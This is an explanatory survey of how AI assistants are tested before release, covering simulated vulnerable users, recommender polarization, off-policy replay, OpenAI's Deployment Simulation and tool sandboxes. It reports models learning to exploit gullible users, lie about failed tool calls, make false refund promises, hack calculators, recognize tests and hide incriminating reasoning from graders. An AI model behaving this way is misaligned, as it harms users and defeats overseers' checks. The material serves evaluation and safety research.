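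Standard tests gave little warning. Two tests of sycophancy checked whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests another one, and whether it praises a poem or an argument more if the user claims to like it. A third test measured how often the model completes a sentence with something toxic. Training on gameable users often barely changed these scores, and it made no difference when 2% of users in the therapy chat were gameable. Assistants also trained on safety data even looked safer on the tests, although they were still harmful in the therapy chat.

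An assistant that has learned to misbehave only with gullible patients passes these tests because they include none. But the harmful habits did carry over to other tasks. An assistant trained only in the advice service also lied about bookings when the researchers put it in the booking service. So including the right kind of user in a test matters more than reproducing the exact training task.

Reading the assistant's reasoning was also an unreliable check. Williams and colleagues asked the version trained with 10% gameable users to write out its reasons before replying, which it had not done in training. It nearly always explained that the harmful advice was good for the user. They then wrote an extreme case in which thousands of doctors were certain that a drug would kill a particular man. The assistant still recommended the drug in 19 of 20 attempts, usually arguing that the doctors were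 wrong. It occasionally admitted bad intent in its reasoning, but far more often it expressed concern for the patient.

### The exploitable feedback was written in

An obvious objection is that the designers built in the harm that the study found. In the overspending conversations, they told the model that predicted ratings that gameable users wanted the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend. In the booking service, they told it that the user doesn't like errors, and they told the assistant that users would not know about an error unless it mentioned one. The booking tool always failed, and users who took the risky action in the advice service always enjoyed it. Given these rewards, it is unsurprising that training moved towards harm. The study shows what an assistant can learn from such users, but does not estimate how often this would happen in a real service.

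Williams and colleagues accept that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, but say they wanted to show that such habits can emerge in plausible settings. They add that, after the 2% test, their result requires only a small share of users to give feedback of this kind. They expect some users to do so because people like validation, rate before the consequences arrive and can't see everything the assistant does, and because a few want to teach it bad behaviour. They did not test real users because repeated deployment would have been expensive and, with these subjects, possibly unethical.

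The reply is convincing for mild harm. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude's users gave above-average ratings to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs or decisions, and most of the experiments on flattery point the same way. There is much less evidence that real people reward a chatbot for recommending methamphetamine. The simulated feedback was also unusually plentiful and clean. One conversation in eight got a thumbs up or down, always in line with the predicted rating, whereas Meta's users left a heart on about one message in a thousand, and real ratings are noisy. A model would learn the same habits much more slowly from real users. But on a service with 500 million weekly users, any 2% of them is 10 million people, so slow learning offers only limited protection.

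A later study suggests that the reward often allowed the assistant to do harm but didn't force it to.

### Other models and other users

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, adapted the therapy, advice and politics services and trained 11 models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. Half of the users were gameable. The training method compared five replies to the same message instead of picking out the extremes from many different conversations. A separate judge model then scored how harmful the replies were, and the main measure was

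gap = harm to gameable users − harm to other users.

The gap is large when the assistant singles out gameable users and zero when it is equally bad with everyone. The three authors also scored 150 replies themselves. The judge agreed with them nearly as well as they agreed with one another, although it was somewhat too lenient in the therapy and advice services.

In the therapy chat, larger models had smaller gaps, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and gap. For advice and politics, larger models exploited gameable users more, with correlations of +0.81 and +0.72. To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice service step by step to resemble the therapy chat. They told the assistant that it was a therapist, described the user's vulnerability explicitly, and removed differences in writing style. The pattern came close to that of the therapy chat only after all three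 changes. Larger models seem better at heeding an explicit warning that a user is vulnerable, but also better at detecting a needy tone and exploiting it.

The therapy result is relevant to the objection about written-in feedback because the same reward led to different habits in different models. Larger models earned high ratings there with much less harm, for example by asking the user questions, which the simulated users also liked. Two models of about 7 billion parameters without the usual assistant training did show large gaps, so the protection came from that training and not from size alone.

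Harm was also hard to predict from the starting model. None of seven existing safety benchmarks predicted the gap consistently across the three services. Three models from the Qwen family, with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters, all began the therapy training with a gap of zero. One model's gap stayed low for the first half of training, then rose sharply and ended up larger than the other two models' gaps. A simulated training run that stopped halfway would have missed this increase.

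Eshuijs and colleagues studied small, fairly old models, and the largest model in either study had 27 billion parameters. Because model size had opposite effects in different services, nobody can extrapolate from these results to a current commercial assistant. A developer would have to run the simulation with the model it intends to train.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, tested whether bad feedback in one service makes a model less honest elsewhere. GPT-4o-mini simulated therapy users, some of whom wanted approval for something harmful. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the rated conversations, then gave it a general deception test unrelated to therapy. When none of the users wanted harmful behavior approved, the trained model behaved deceptively in 27.9% of cases. The rate was 31.1% when 10% of users wanted such approval and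 the model was trained with KTO, and 32.2% when all users wanted it.

The increase is small and uneven, since training with 20% biased users produced slightly less deception than training with 10%. The paper also gives identical baseline scores for KTO and a simpler training method, so the KTO figures may not have their own baseline. On a separate test of honesty under pressure, the score fell from 48.0 to 41.4 with only 5% biased users. Dishonesty may therefore spread a little beyond the service where it was rewarded, an effect that Williams and colleagues' standard tests mostly did not detect. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) extends this research from deception to persuasion that distorts or coerces.

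### Recommenders that change their users

All of these conversations were too short to show an assistant gradually changing what a person wants. Williams and colleagues tried up to ten exchanges, but training became unstable and the harm didn't grow much. Researchers had already simulated this kind of change for recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see on news sites and social media.

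In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) trained a program to make 30 recommendations in a row to a simulated reader, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. The program's reward was the number of clicks. One reader started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. The researchers also made readers more likely to click on their own side's articles after seeing the opposing side's, up to a limit of 75%, an effect loosely based on studies of social media.

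The program learned a three-phase strategy. It used roughly the first quarter of the recommendations to identify the reader's political side. In the second quarter, it mainly showed this left-wing reader right-wing articles, although the reader rarely clicked on them. In the second half, it showed left-wing articles, which the reader now liked more than before.

Showing right-wing articles first loses clicks initially but gains more later. The reader has a 0.1 chance of clicking on a right-wing article and a 0.4 chance of clicking on a left-wing one, so each right-wing article loses 0.3 expected clicks. If, for example, seven of them raise the chance of a click on left-wing articles to 0.75, the system loses 2.1 expected clicks on those seven and gains 0.35 on each later left-wing article.

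| Left-wing articles still to come | Clicks given up | Clicks gained | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.1 | 1.75 | −0.35 |
| 15 | 2.1 | 5.25 | +3.15 |

A program that maximized only the next click would never do this, but one that also counts future clicks will if enough recommendations remain. The program used the mirror-image strategy on right-wing readers but didn't polarize centrists, since it couldn't in this simulation. Kasirzadeh and Evans found that a crude strategy without deliberate polarization earned similar rewards, but their program kept learning the polarizing one when they retrained it.

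As in the therapy chat, the designers had written the weakness into the simulation. But Kasirzadeh and Evans also offer a way to distinguish exploitation from ordinary good service. They compare the trained program with the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on readers' preferences. If the two recommend different things in the same situation, the trained program is using its influence over readers.

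Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, worked on measuring such changes before release. They scored the items that simulated users chose against the users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations. The last is a rough stand-in for how tastes change without a recommender.

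| Recommender | Current preferences | Starting preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximizes long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Same, also rewarded by the other two standards | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender looks best if a developer measures only engagement. But what users ended up choosing had no value by their original preferences. Rewarding the recommender for meeting the other two standards as well corrected this, but engagement fell by about 30%, a loss that a company might not accept.

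These scores used the simulated users' true preferences, which developers cannot see in real users, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer preferences from records of what users had been shown and had chosen. It overestimated the long-term recommender, giving it 2.05 by the standard of random recommendations when its true score was −1.09. The model still ranked the corrected recommender higher. Measures from a learned simulator may therefore be better for comparing versions than for deciding whether one is safe. The researchers had also chosen a setting in which changing people's preferences would benefit the recommender, which is not true of every real service.

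Feedback can capture some of these effects if people give their ratings later. In *RLHS* (2025), raters saw the simulated consequences of an AI consultant's advice before judging it. In simulations and in experiments with people, training on these ratings served users' actual interests better than training on immediate ratings did, and users remained satisfied. The method depends on simulating the consequences correctly, which is harder when they unfold over many steps.

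### A rehearsal for the learning process

These experiments tested different parts of the problem, but a developer can combine their methods into one procedure.

1. **Mix in rare vulnerable users.** Most simulated users should rate roughly as past users did. About 2% should have a specific weakness, such as wanting approval for a relapse, with clues to it in their messages or in the assistant's notes on them. Their instructions have to be explicit, because a general model left to itself may object to false or harmful advice that real people would accept, as Huang's tests of GPT-6 Luna showed. Past complaints are a good source of weaknesses to include, since the rehearsal can't reveal one that no simulated user has.
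2. **Run a second copy of the training without them.** In this copy, the same people appear with the same messages but rate like everyone else. Habits that emerge only in the first copy come from the exploitable ratings. This is Kasirzadeh and Evans's comparison, applied to ratings.
3. **Continue for many rounds and keep every version.** The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model shows why a clean result halfway through is not enough. Each round needs thousands of conversations, because 2% of 160 is only about three.
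4. **Test every version on each group separately.** If an assistant harms half of its vulnerable users and they make up 2% of the total, 300 randomly chosen conversations will contain about three harmful ones. The same number with vulnerable users alone will contain about 150. Even if only one in a hundred of those conversations goes wrong, 300 of them have a 95% chance of including at least one. The judge should differ from the model that supplied the ratings, and people should read a sample, because judge models miss subtle steering.
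5. **Record what happened to the user, apart from the ratings.** Depending on the service, this might be whether a ticket exists, whether the user relapsed, or whether they still hold a false belief ten conversations later. These results should stay out of the reward. If the developer later decides to train on them, it needs a new measure for checking.

A widening gap between the groups is a reason to stop, and so are ratings that rise while outcomes get worse. The flattering GPT-4o update had high ratings but no separate measure of this kind.

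The result still depends on how the developer assumes vulnerable users behave, so it is better to repeat the rehearsal with several assumptions. The developer could try vulnerable shares of 0.5%, 2% and 10%, and preferences for the harmful reply of half a point, one point and three points, then see roughly where the habit starts and compare that with the ratings of past users. If the assistant learns to encourage drinking only when 10% of users prefer such replies by three points, and past ratings show a preference of half a point among 1%, the planned training is probably safe in this respect. If a preference of half a point among 1% is enough to produce the habit, the developer should change the reward before any real user rates a reply.

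## Replaying recorded conversations with a new model

The rehearsals described so far depend on how their designers imagine users. A company whose assistant is already in use has records of what people wrote, what the assistant replied and how people reacted. It can use the recorded reactions to estimate how people would have rated a new model. It can also judge the replies the new model writes when given the recorded conversations.

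### Reweighting old reactions

The simplest estimate uses only the cases in which the old and new systems make the same choice. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) applies this method to programs that pick news stories for Yahoo's front page. The site had shown stories at random and recorded the clicks. For each recorded visit, the researchers checked which story the new program would have shown, and discarded the visit if the visitor had seen a different one. The remaining clicks have the same distribution as in a live test, as with Mandel and colleagues' queues. With 20 stories to choose from, about one visit in 20 remains. This method is also impractical for open conversation, because two language models hardly ever write the same reply word for word.

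Estimating a system's performance from data that another system collected is called off-policy evaluation. Instead of discarding records, a developer can weight each recorded reaction by how much likelier the new model is to give the recorded reply. Let *x*ᵢ be a conversation, *y*ᵢ the old model's reply and *r*ᵢ the user's reaction. With *n* records, the estimate is

(1/*n*) × Σ *r*ᵢ × π_new(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ) / π_old(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ),

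where π(*y* | *x*) is a model's probability of replying *y* to *x*. Suppose that an assistant has only two possible replies to a question, a short one and a detailed one, and that the log contains 100 conversations.

| Reply | Old model's probability | New model's probability | Weight | Thumbs up in the log | Weighted thumbs up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 80% | 40% | 0.5 | 40 of 80 | 20 |
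| Detailed | 20% | 60% | 3 | 18 of 20 | 54 |

The old model got a thumbs up from 58 of 100 users, and replaying their conversations gives an estimate of 74% for the new model, which nobody has used yet. The estimate is sensitive to the 18 users who gave a thumbs up to a detailed reply. Each of their ratings counts three times because the new model is three times as likely to give a detailed reply. If two of them had not rated, the estimate would fall to 68%.

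This problem gets much worse with long text. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the words and parts of words that a model writes one at a time. If the new model is 5% more likely to choose each of 200 tokens, the weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000, and if it is 5% less likely, the weight is about 0.00004. A single record can then outweigh all the others. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) reports the weights between a model's first attempts at competition maths problems and its second attempts after feedback. The natural logarithm of the weight averaged 0.13 per token but 142 for a whole answer, or a weight of roughly 10⁶².

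*Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the squared error of such estimates can double with every step, so ten more steps can require a thousand times as much data. This problem is called the "curse of horizon", after *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018).

One solution is to ignore the exact wording. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) evaluates only the tool and style a health coach chose at each turn, and caps the weights at 50. The cap makes the estimates steadier but biases them. The paper doesn't claim they hold for long conversations.

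Another solution is to compare meanings. In *OTROPE* (2026), Xiang, Zhang and Cai have a judge model score the new model's replies, then correct the average with old replies that people have rated:

estimate = average judge score + Σ *w*ᵢ × (human ratingᵢ − judge scoreᵢ).

The weight *w*ᵢ is large when an old reply is similar in meaning to what the new model writes. If the judge overrates flattery and the new model flatters more, old flattering replies get more weight and the correction grows. The method beat the alternatives in the researchers' tests, but it has little relevant data when the new model writes a kind of reply that the old one never wrote. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) avoids weights by training a model to simulate what would have happened next, but this reintroduces simulator errors.

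### Learning from recorded chats

Developers can also train an assistant on recorded conversations. This avoids having it learn by talking to people, which is tedious because its early replies are mostly nonsense. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a review of the field, traces this approach in dialogue back to a 2008 flight-booking system.

In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) trained a chatbot on a fixed log of open conversations and tested it before release. They wanted it to learn from people without picking up abuse from them, as Tay had. To build the log, they put more than 40 chatbots online and collected 14,232 pairs of user messages and replies. They rewarded the chatbot mainly for features of the user's text, such as its length, how positive it was and how many times it contained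 "ha", but also for asking questions.

As with reaction models, training can favour unusual replies whose rewards are overestimated. A system that learns from a fixed log can't try these replies and discover the error, as a system that learns live would. The simplest version of the chatbot asked a question in every turn and always wrote replies of the maximum length, producing phrases like "where did you say to me?"

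The researchers therefore penalized the chatbot for departing from its original language model, much as Meta later did when training on hearts. They also used the lowest of several reward estimates. In live conversations with 90 people, the best version with the penalty scored 14.7 out of 35, compared with 11.9 for the simplest version.

A second study had a less encouraging result. In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) used 45,179 pairs and had 80 people rate the chatbots.

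| Chatbot | Total rating (out of 35) | Variety (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning from the log | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Trained on the log, no penalty | 8.7 | 1.2 |
| Trained on the log, with penalty | 12.2 | 2.7 |

The penalty helped again, and the chatbots trained with it got more laughter and positive messages from users than the original. But people still preferred the original. The trained chatbots repeated themselves, perhaps because they had learned only a narrow range of high-reward conversations from the small log. Votes were also too rare to be a good training signal, even though the researchers had encouraged users to vote. Learning from a log spared people the chatbot's trial and error, but training still raised the reward while making the conversation worse.

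### OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

In modern replay, the new model writes its own reply, so no weights are needed. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version, called Deployment Simulation. Williams also led the experiments with gameable users. The method has five steps.

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
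2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the list.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the instructions for the language models that grade the replies, and count how often each kind occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

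The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve harmful content or influence, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The researchers made only the GPT-5.4 forecasts without knowing the outcome.

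The researchers compared Deployment Simulation with OpenAI's existing test, which uses "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. They compared the two on nine kinds of harmful content over three releases. In 13 of the 27 cases, the rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment Simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of those 13 cases (92%), and the existing test did so in 7 (54%).

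Much of that difference comes from extremism cases, which account for three of the challenging prompts' six misses. Neither the old nor the new model had failed any extremism prompt, so the test predicted no change. Without those cases, Deployment Simulation was right 9 times out of 10 and the challenging prompts 7 times. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, Deployment Simulation was right 8 times and the challenging prompts 9 times. A developer doesn't know before release which changes will be large, so Deployment Simulation's overall record of 20 correct out of 27 is a better guide to how far to trust the direction it predicts.

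According to OpenAI, the forecasts of exact rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7 in 100,000.

### The comparison that failed

Before looking at the results for GPT-5.4, the researchers registered a prediction that their forecasts would beat a very simple one, that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They did not. Deployment Simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average error was slightly higher (*p* = 0.66). The registered measure of error for a forecast rate *p*, when *K* of *N* replies misbehave, was

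−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*.

This measure is larger when the observed count is more surprising given the forecast. Common kinds of misbehaviour affect the average most, so a few of them largely decided the result. The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating facts it has indicated are untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
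| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needlessly asking for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was very accurate, while the previous rate would have been far off. The forecast for false facts was poor enough to offset that advantage. Across all 20 kinds of behavior, Deployment Simulation was closer than the previous rate for 8 of the 11 whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. It therefore seems to improve on assuming no change mainly when a new model behaves differently from the old one.

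The researchers first registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before they looked at the outcomes. The new forecasts were still blind, but they came after the release, so they could not have informed the decision to release the model. The original forecasts did not beat the previous rates either. Deployment Simulation did forecast rates better than the challenging prompts for 6 of 9 kinds of harmful content (*p* = 0.047), but the researchers had corrected an error in that comparison after seeing the outcomes, so they don't count it as confirmation.

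The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall sharply to 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but it tripled to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed conversations that users had held with GPT-5.4 itself. The model and the conversations are the same, so any difference between these replays and the real replies must come from the simulated conditions, such as how tools respond. Differences between replays of old and new conversations come from changes in what users write. The simulated conditions caused most of the largest errors. Without the errors they caused, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because a developer can improve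 its own simulation more easily than it can predict how users will change.

For a model that learns from user reactions, the error about emotional dependence is more worrying. The simulation predicted a slight fall in the rate, but it rose to about two and a half times the previous model's. Users may well reward this kind of misbehaviour, so a developer would especially want to know about it before release.

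Flattery is not on the list of 20. A developer could add a grader for it, but accurate forecasts would not show that the grader works. The same graders produce both the forecast and the "actual" rate, so a grader that missed half of all flattery would miss it in both.

### Whether the model can tell that it is a test

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would with real users. Replay reduces this recognition, called evaluation awareness, because the conversations are real up to the last reply. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked it to classify each as real use or a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about being in a safety test or about how its behaviour would be checked or graded.

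| Source | Classified as a test | Mentions a safety test | Reasons about checks or grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a programming test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

Across all six groups of traditional tests, the model classified between 98.9% and 100% of conversations as tests. It mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". It also mistook 5.38% of real conversations for tests, mostly ones in which people were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. It classified replayed conversations as tests about equally often, so replaying a conversation seems to add few clues that it is a test.

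This removes one reason to distrust a good result, but the graders can still miss misbehaviour. To check for dishonesty, they read the model's reasoning as well as its reply, and newer models reveal less in their reasoning. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports replaying more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra got about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the previous model. But OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning, so some of the drop may reflect misbehaviour that the graders could no longer see.

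Traditional tests of Astra had the opposite weakness. Transformer, a publication about AI, reported in September 2026 that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had found high evaluation awareness (recognition by the model that it is being tested). Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about whether the model was aligned. Evaluation awareness probably matters less for habits such as saying goodbye too early, which the model has no reason to hide.

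### Public conversations and private ones

Only the company that runs an assistant has recent records of its use. To test whether outsiders could use public data instead, OpenAI's researchers replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three models and forecast how often each model would misbehave. These forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

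That is a useful result for conversations two to three years old. OpenAI says in a companion post that the forecasts were worst for technical work and tasks involving tools, where use has changed most since WildChat was collected. Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning. When the graders had no access to it, the average error for the forms of dishonesty rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the increase could be due to chance. WildChat may also work less well for other companies' models, since all its conversations were with ChatGPT.

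For the private replays, OpenAI used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models. It left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. It automatically removed names and other identifying details, and published only overall rates. These choices protect users, but replay may miss some of the conversations in which a bad reply would do the most harm, because people may be more likely to use a temporary chat for a medical or marital problem.

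### Failures too rare to appear

If a failure occurs in a share *p* of replies, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* replays is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a failure occurs once in ten million replies, a million replays have about a 9.5% chance of producing it at least once (1 − (1 − 0.0000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰). Raising that chance to 95% would take about 30 million replays. Yet on a service that sends a billion replies a day, the same failure would happen about 100 times a day. Even if a million replays produce no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about three in a million.

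OpenAI says its experiments could not measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. Unknown kinds of misbehaviour are even harder to find, because one strange reply is easy to overlook. When OpenAI audited about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4, it assumed the audit would detect any new kind that appeared at least ten times. The audit found nothing new, but on that assumption this rules out only kinds that occur in more than about one in 35,000 replies. The only evidence that the audit works comes from one fairly common misbehaviour, calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. The audit found it in a simulated release of that model, but OpenAI ran this test only after the real release.

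Developers can find more rare failures by replaying risky conversations more often, then correcting for this when they estimate the overall rate. Suppose a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, and only in the 1% that are about medication. Within those conversations, the rate is one in 100,000, so replaying a million of them would produce about ten failures. Multiplying the measured rate by 0.01 gives the overall rate. The weights are stable because they apply to whole groups of conversations instead of individual tokens. OpenAI's alignment blog describes a tool of this kind, LASER, which combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the conversations most worth checking. But a developer who replays only conversations about medication will miss failures that occur elsewhere, so this approach works best for dangers somebody has already thought of.

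### The user's answer and the next round of training

Replay doesn't show how the user would have reacted to the new reply. The user wrote the next message in the log in response to the old one. If that message was "that's not what I asked", nobody knows whether the user would have said the same to the new model.

In preliminary experiments, OpenAI's researchers found that simulating further turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts. This makes sense for counting harmful replies, since each grader looks at only one reply, but it is little evidence about a system that learns from what the user does next. Sheahan, one of the same researchers, reports in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (2026) that reasoning models can find unknown kinds of misbehaviour from how users respond. Replay can't provide that evidence about a new model because it doesn't show how users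 would respond to the new model's replies.

Replay can also understate habits that build up during a conversation. In a real conversation, a flattering assistant's tenth reply follows nine flattering replies of its own, but in replay it follows nine replies by the old model, which may have been more critical. The user's recorded messages were also responses to the old model, and people write differently to an assistant that has been agreeing with them.

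To study later rounds of training, a developer could score the replayed replies with a reaction model, train the assistant on those scores, and replay the same conversations with the result. Repeating this would show how training on the reaction model's scores changes the assistant over time. But every opening would still come from a conversation with the original model, so the replays would become less representative of real use as the assistant changed. If a later version started saying goodbye too early, for example, real users would write things like "wait, I haven't finished", but the log would contain few such messages.

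Replay is better suited to comparing the versions. Each version answers the same messages, so differences in the replies come from the model rather than from differences between users. This can make even a small change easy to detect. At the rates Meta measured, 10,000 replayed messages would produce about 72 replies containing "bye" from the baseline and 200 from the moderate version. That difference is far too large to be chance, and a developer could find it before any user had talked to the new version.

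## Sandboxes for assistants that act through tools

Replaying a chat is safe because nobody receives the new reply. But an assistant that books, buys, edits or sends changes things outside the conversation, so testing it with real tools would issue real refunds and send real emails. Suh and colleagues' training used roughly 100,000 simulated conversations. If each had involved a $50 order and a working refund tool, and the assistant had wrongly refunded one order in a hundred, the mistaken refunds would have totaled $50,000.

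Preventing harm is only one reason to imitate the assistant's surroundings. When an assistant uses tools, the next thing it sees is often a tool's response, such as an order record or an error, instead of a message from the user. Write *s* for the state of the outside systems, *a* for the assistant's action and *s*′ for the state afterwards. Besides the user's messages and the reward, the rehearsal then needs

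P(response, *s*′ | *s*, *a*).

A simulated customer can't supply the response to a tool call, because customers don't know what is in a shop's database. The new state of the database matters as much as the response, because when the assistant refunds an order and looks it up again, the order must show the refund.

### The parts of a sandbox

| Part | What it does | In an online shop |
|---|---|---|
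| Isolated machine | runs the assistant's commands where they can't reach the developer's other systems | a temporary virtual computer |
| Copied files | lets the assistant edit and delete without touching the originals | copies of the returns policy and email templates |
| Mock accounts and databases | accept orders and payments and remember every change, with no real people or money involved | invented customers with invented orders |
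| Blocked or read-only network | keeps messages and changes from getting out | the assistant can read a courier's tracking page but can't book a collection |
| Logging | records each action and response where the assistant can't alter the record | a list of refunds with times and amounts |
| Reset | restores the starting state after each run | the order is open again |

Resetting the sandbox between runs is particularly important in training. Suh and colleagues compared the rewards of five conversations that had started the same way. If the first run in such a comparison refunds an order and the sandbox isn't reset, the second run starts with the order already refunded. The rewards then differ for reasons unrelated to how well the assistant did.

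### One refund request

Suppose a shop gives refunds within 30 days, and a simulated customer wants one for a lamp that arrived 40 days ago.

1. The program restores the mock database and tells the simulator what the customer wants and how patient they are.
2. The customer writes that the lamp flickers and asks for their money back.
3. The assistant looks up the order. The database returns the date and price, and the log records the request.
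4. The assistant decides what to do. If it uses the refund tool, the order record changes but no money moves.
5. The assistant writes to the customer, who gives a thumbs up or down. The simulator sees only what a customer would see, which is the message and not the database.
6. The program turns the rating into a reward, saves the log and the final state of the database, and resets everything.

The table gives three possible outcomes. A thumbs up counts as +1 and a thumbs down as −1. The database scores +1 if it complies with the returns policy and −1 if it doesn't.

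| What the assistant does | Rating | Database |
|---|---|---|
| Explains the 30-day limit and offers a repair | −1 | +1 |
| Issues the refund against the policy | +1 | −1 |
| Promises a refund but doesn't issue one | +1 | +1 |

Training on ratings alone would favour the improper refund and the false promise equally. A developer might therefore add the database check to the reward with a weight *w*:

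*R* = rating + *w* × database check.

The honest refusal now earns *w* − 1, the improper refund 1 − *w* and the false promise 1 + *w*. When *w* is above 1, the refusal earns more than the improper refund. But the false promise always earns 2 more than the refusal, because it also leaves the database as the policy requires.

A developer can catch the false promise by checking the log, which contains no refund to match the message. They can also move the sandbox's clock forward a week, show the simulated customer a bank statement without the refund, and let the customer change their rating. Without a check like these, the assistant may learn to lie about its tool use, as it did in the booking service with gameable users. If a rehearsal is meant only to show what the assistant learns from the ratings, the developer leaves both checks out of the reward.

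### A second model in place of the tools

A coding assistant's environment is harder to copy than a shop's database, because one session can involve hundreds of tool calls that depend on the state of files, servers and websites at that moment. Williams and colleagues faced this problem when they extended Deployment Simulation, OpenAI's replay method, to coding. Rebuilding everything was often infeasible, and giving an unreleased model access to live systems could have caused the harm they were trying to forecast.

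They used about 120,000 coding sessions in which OpenAI's own staff had worked with GPT-5.4. The newer GPT-5.5 redid the final turn of each session, and whenever it used a tool, GPT-5.4 made up the response. This tool simulator had four aids:

- the original session, so that it could repeat a recorded response to an identical call and adapt one for a similar call
- the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container where the simulator could run any command that didn't need the network
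- a searchable database of tool calls and responses from other sessions
- read-only access to network services

The original session also helps the simulator reproduce failures such as a lost connection. These failures are worth keeping in the simulation because models often misbehave when a tool unexpectedly fails.

To measure realism, the researchers gave a judge model the opening of a session with two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. When the simulation used no aids, the judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all four aids, that rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid seemed to help by itself, and the benefits added up.

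The 11.6% shows that the judge could recognize a crude simulation, so the later result isn't just due to a careless judge. But the judge was also based on GPT-5.4, and no people took part. Over eight rounds, the researchers had alternately rewritten the simulator's instructions to fool the judge and the judge's instructions to catch the simulator. Another judge might notice signs that this one missed. A convincing response can also be wrong. For example, the simulator might report that a program passed tests it would actually have failed.

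In a second, more direct check, GPT-5.4 redid its own sessions with simulated tools. OpenAI says the rate of misbehavior matched that of the real sessions "just about, within error bars".

The method would be harder to use with an assistant that learns from its users. The original session is less useful when the new model takes different steps, which becomes more likely with each round of training. Like other forms of replay, the experiment also had no user reactions. A language model inventing the tool responses also has to keep track of a refund it approved ten calls earlier, whereas a database stores it. A mock database is therefore better for the refund request, and invented responses are more useful for systems the shop can't copy, such as a courier's website.

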